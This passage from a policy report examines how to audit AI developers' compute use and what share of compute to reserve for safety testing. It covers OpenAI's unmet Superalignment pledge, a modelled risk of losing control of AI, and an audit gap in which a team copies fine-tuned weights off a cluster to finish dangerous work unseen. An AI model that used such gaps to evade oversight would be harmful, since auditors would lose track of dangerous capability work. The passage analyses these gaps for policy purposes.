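Confidentiality also limits what an auditor can see. Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no transcript of their requests. Dean and Larsen's log then holds only the key, the model, the number of tokens and similar details, so an auditor can confirm that the work took place but can't read the requests.

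To avoid the problem of classifying safety research, AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. Companies would then gain little by labeling capability work as safety research, because their competitors could read it. This could work well for much safety research, but it's poorly suited to worst-case fine-tuning, where the code, data and outputs show how to make a dangerous model. The proposal lets researchers ask auditors for further redactions, but dangerous-capability work would need that exception nearly every time. For this kind of work, it's better to have an auditor who sees everything and publishes only hours, labels and unresolved discrepancies.

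### Grants on public clusters

Auditing a project on a public cluster is easier in most respects than auditing a developer that reports its own compute use. The cluster operator's scheduler records usage, rather than the team using the chips, and the operator knows how many chips it has. The operator also gains little by hiding a project's hours, whereas a developer is reporting entirely on its own conduct.

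The scale is also manageable. In the 512-GPU illustration, the monthly fine-tuning budget of 92,160 GPU-hours covers about 18 first grants of 5,000 GPU-hours, if each is used in full. An auditor could read every project's files instead of sampling them. The nine-hour biothreat job, which a company-wide sample would almost never find, would be one entry in a fairly short list.

Auditing a grant on a public cluster is also a narrower task, because the auditor can compare the jobs the team ran with the project it described in its application. A developer's auditor has to decide whether each piece of work advanced safety or capability, which even the people doing it may dispute.

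Standard Slurm records on public clusters have no fields for the model or the dataset, both of which appear in Dean and Larsen's log. A cluster's operator could require extra entries for each fine-tuning job: the weights it started from, the data it used, the job that launched it and where it saved the new weights. An auditor could then compare these entries with the files in storage and rerun a job if they don't match.

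Such an audit covers only what happens on the cluster. Unless the operator keeps modified weights in its own storage, a team could do everything it described, then copy the weights out and finish the dangerous part on rented chips. The audit would miss this because every hour used on the cluster would still be accounted for.

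## How much of a developer's compute should be reserved for safety work?

Audited accounts can show how a developer divides its compute, but not what the right division is. Most dangerous-capability tests of unreleased models run on the developer's own chips, where they compete for capacity with paying customers and research on stronger models. Several proposals would reserve a share of compute for safety, but they differ on what total the share is taken from.

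### Pledges and proposals

OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, promising in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" over four years to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, so the pledge did not obviously cover tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would equal only 1.25 percent of the total four years later.

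OpenAI never came close to giving its Superalignment team the 20 percent of its computing power it had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team whom Kahn interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI reassessed the budget for the team's compute every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" compute between reviews. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, puts the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

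OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20 percent of the company's compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This time the commitment was to "safety measures" in general, which could include the misuse filters a company needs to run anyway.

Other proposals involve similar amounts. Gan cites a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors that calls for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests legal minimums that would apply once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. For example, a developer might have to use 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 percent for improving its models. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough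 to be tolerable even if companies spent it all on capability research. A developer could also meet it by donating compute to safety non-profits, which would give outside evaluators a new source of compute.

The proposals all come to between 20 and 25 percent of a developer's total compute if research takes two thirds of that total, as it roughly does at Anthropic. A third of research compute is then 22 percent of the total. Anthropic's own figure of 6 percent of research compute, from one week in July 2026, would be about 4 percent of the total.

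The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes no fixed share. It wants CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, to define in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky. If that threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving compute and staff from the riskiest research to safety work, to society's defences or to wider use of existing AI. The think tank does not think current automation justifies this.

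The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't set an amount of compute for safety work either. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and give oversight to a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026).

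At a follow-up meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A company could meet all these deadlines without giving its testers the compute they need.

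### Who should give up the compute?

Gan provides the fullest analysis of where extra safety compute should come from. Gan models a developer that is assumed to initially devote 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The risk is that people permanently lose control of AI. More capable models increase this risk, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk without reducing service to customers by more than a set amount or delaying any capability milestone by more than a year.

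If a developer takes compute for safety work from serving customers, stronger models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it takes the compute from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each dangerous level of capability, although the world also spends longer at each level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that will become available when capability research finishes.

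Gan assumes that the value of customer service grows with the square root of the compute behind it. In the main case, customers go from 45 to 35.2 percent of compute and safety research rises to 14.8 percent. The cost to customers during the takeoff period is:

1 − √(35.2 / 45) ≈ 11.5 percent of the value of their service

Gan then compares where the next percentage point of safety compute could come from. In the table, "risk" is cumulative hazard H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Lost service is in the model's own units.

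| Source of the next point | Cut in risk | Lost service | Cut per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the compute it frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking safety compute from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because it also prolongs the takeoff period and gives safety research more time. The loss from this delay depends on how much of the research compute customers can use after takeoff, when capability research is assumed to be no longer needed. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95 percent. Delaying that jump is a large loss, so it is better to take the safety compute from customers now. But chips installed for training may be poorly suited to serving customers.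 If customers can't use any of the freed compute, their share returns to 45 percent and the loss from delay is much smaller, so it is better to take the safety compute from capability research.

The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Finishing would then raise the value of their service by:

√(63.5 / 35.2) − 1 ≈ 34 percent

The corresponding increase is 64 percent if customers can use all the freed compute and 13 percent if they can use none.

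### What reverses the answer

The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. In each row below, one assumption changes enough that the same source is cheaper whether or not customers can use the freed compute.

| Changed assumption | New threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Capability research starts with 35 percent | 46.6% | Customers |
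| Customers may lose 34.5 percent of their service, not 11.5 | 106.5% | Research |
| Extra customer compute loses value faster (fourth root) | 239.9% | Research |
| Extra customer compute loses value more slowly (power of ¾) | 42.9% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0% | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

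A threshold above 100 percent means that research is cheaper no matter how much compute customers can use. The length of the takeoff period hardly affects the threshold, which stays between about 60 and 64 percent for periods of 9, 18 and 36 months.

Anthropic's accounts, which are relevant to the first two rows, show that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. In Gan's model, research becomes the cheaper source of safety compute in every case once its share passes 64 percent. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability research rather than by rationing customers further. For 2025, the lower bound on the share outside paying customers was 62 percent, just below the 64 percent threshold.

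The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 73 and 64 percent suggests. The 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, as Gan acknowledges. The filing puts training, research and internal use at no less than 66 percent. If 6 percent of that was safety work, about 62 percent remains, slightly below the 64 percent at which the answer changes. The figures also measure dollars, not chip time. They support looking to capability research first at Anthropic, but the answer could differ at other developers. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development.

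Gan's risk figures come from an assumed scenario and aren't forecasts. The starting 75 percent probability of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. A constant 14.8 percent safety share reduces that risk to 58 percent, and having customers make the same sacrifice earlier in the period reduces it to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the earlier sacrifice reduces it to 14 percent. The funding threshold is the same for both starting risks, so people who disagree about the level of risk could still agree on who should pay.

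The model is only an indirect guide to dangerous-capability testing. It treats safety research as a single activity that steadily reduces the risk of losing control of AI, and it leaves out deliberate misuse. Finding that an AI system can break into company networks makes nobody safer unless someone then delays the release or adds safeguards.

### Would a fixed share work?

A share of 20 percent is far more than the largest developers need for evaluations. Twenty percent of Anthropic's estimated fleet would supply about 80 million H100-hours in two weeks, enough for roughly 1,300 of the 60,000-hour cyber evaluations budgeted earlier. Even 1 percent would cover 66 of them, or eight of the long reinforcement-learning runs. Most of a large safety share would therefore go to other work, such as alignment research and monitoring, and a company could reserve the full share and still run its dangerous-capability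 tests badly.

A developer could also meet the share reserved for safety with work that makes its models more capable. The AI Futures Project's proposal allots 25 percent of compute to published safety research and leaves 5 percent for capability research. For its projections, the group assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research, which would double the effect of the original 5 percent.

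Compulsory publication would make this less rewarding, and Dean and Larsen's strict definition of capability work would rule it out, but neither approach suits worst-case fine-tuning. The AI Futures Project also suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company's models would gain from its safety work, so that the regulator could adjust the minimum.

Gan's results suggest that this overlap between safety and capability is the main problem with setting a share in advance. Gan chose fixed shares without knowing how productive safety research would be, then compared the resulting risk with the risk under the best fixed share tested with that knowledge. In the main case, the two were within 0.15 percentage points of each other if safety work didn't advance capability. If it did, the gap reached 5.9 points when customers could use all the freed compute. The overlap speeds up progress and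 so reduces the loss to customers, which means the regulator could have required more safety research than it did.

A share also measures what goes into safety work, not what comes out. The report that OpenAI's team got the oldest hardware shows one way to make a share look better than it is. Converting old chips into H100-equivalents would fix that, but no conversion can correct for poor experiments. Returns may also diminish quickly. Under Gan's assumptions, raising safety research from 5 to 20 percent of compute makes learning only 1.5 times as fast:

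½ + ½ × √(20 / 5) = 1.5

The best argument for reserving a share of compute is that auditors can count chip-hours, whereas nobody can yet reliably measure how much risk a piece of research removes. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a legal limit on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, but admits that governments could abuse such judgements more easily. Output is simpler to measure for evaluations, because a regulator or auditor could specify the tests, the number of attempts and the token budgets, then check that the developer ran them.

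Timing is a more practical difficulty because demand for testing surges before releases. A team that does a quarter's testing in two weeks needs 6.5 times its average compute during those weeks. Even a generous quarterly share could leave testers without chips when they need them. The refused flex requests at OpenAI are the closest public evidence of this problem, although they concerned research projects, not pre-release tests. A developer could avoid the shortage by letting testers save unused hours and displace other jobs before a release, much like the urgent reserve on a shared cluster.

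Researchers also disagree about when a slowdown or extra safety work is most useful. The AI Futures Project concedes that reserving a constant share of compute for safety gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels. It would prefer to slow down later, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's model, by contrast, the best rule paid for by customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and reduces that share to 5 percent by the middle of capability development, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows.

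The dispute depends partly on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. Gan's baseline assumes no increase. Productivity would have to more than triple during the takeoff period before the best plan could shift compute from customers to safety research over time. Someone who expects AI to transform safety research could reasonably expect a larger increase than that.

### The case against a mandate

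Some opponents object to any compulsory share. The Institute for Progress warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, and that a new regulatory body could concentrate power in a few companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also worked on the think tank's report, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they propose starting with measures that are useful even if the risks prove small, such as more transparency. This is a strong argument against imposing a 25 percent minimum now, but a weaker one against reserving the small amount of compute that evaluation needs.

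Trump favors letting AI companies police themselves, but the record of voluntary promises is discouraging. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that a company that stopped alone would lose its credibility on risk while others went ahead. The same argument could justify abandoning a costly commitment to reserve compute for safety, though a legal minimum for all American developers would largely answer it.

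Such a law would not apply to Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. It argues that the United States could speed up again if its lead were in danger, but that depends on the government noticing the danger in time.

Legal authority is another obstacle. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal objects that no existing US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so Congress would have to pass a new one. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, but accepts that some of its measures may need congressional approval.

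Others suspect that safety rules mainly protect large companies. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary from AI Central, attributes this view to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. A percentage requirement is fairer to small developers than the objection implies, because the compute they must reserve shrinks with their fleet. But the cost of an audit and the compute needed for a thorough test don't shrink in the same way. An evaluation that takes 60,000 chip-hours would use a negligible share of Anthropic's compute, but about 18 percent of two weeks' chip time for a developer with 1,000 H100s. Public funding could cover part of the cost. The Institute for Progress already recommends that CAISI be able to subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams, and the government could extend the subsidy to evaluations by small developers.
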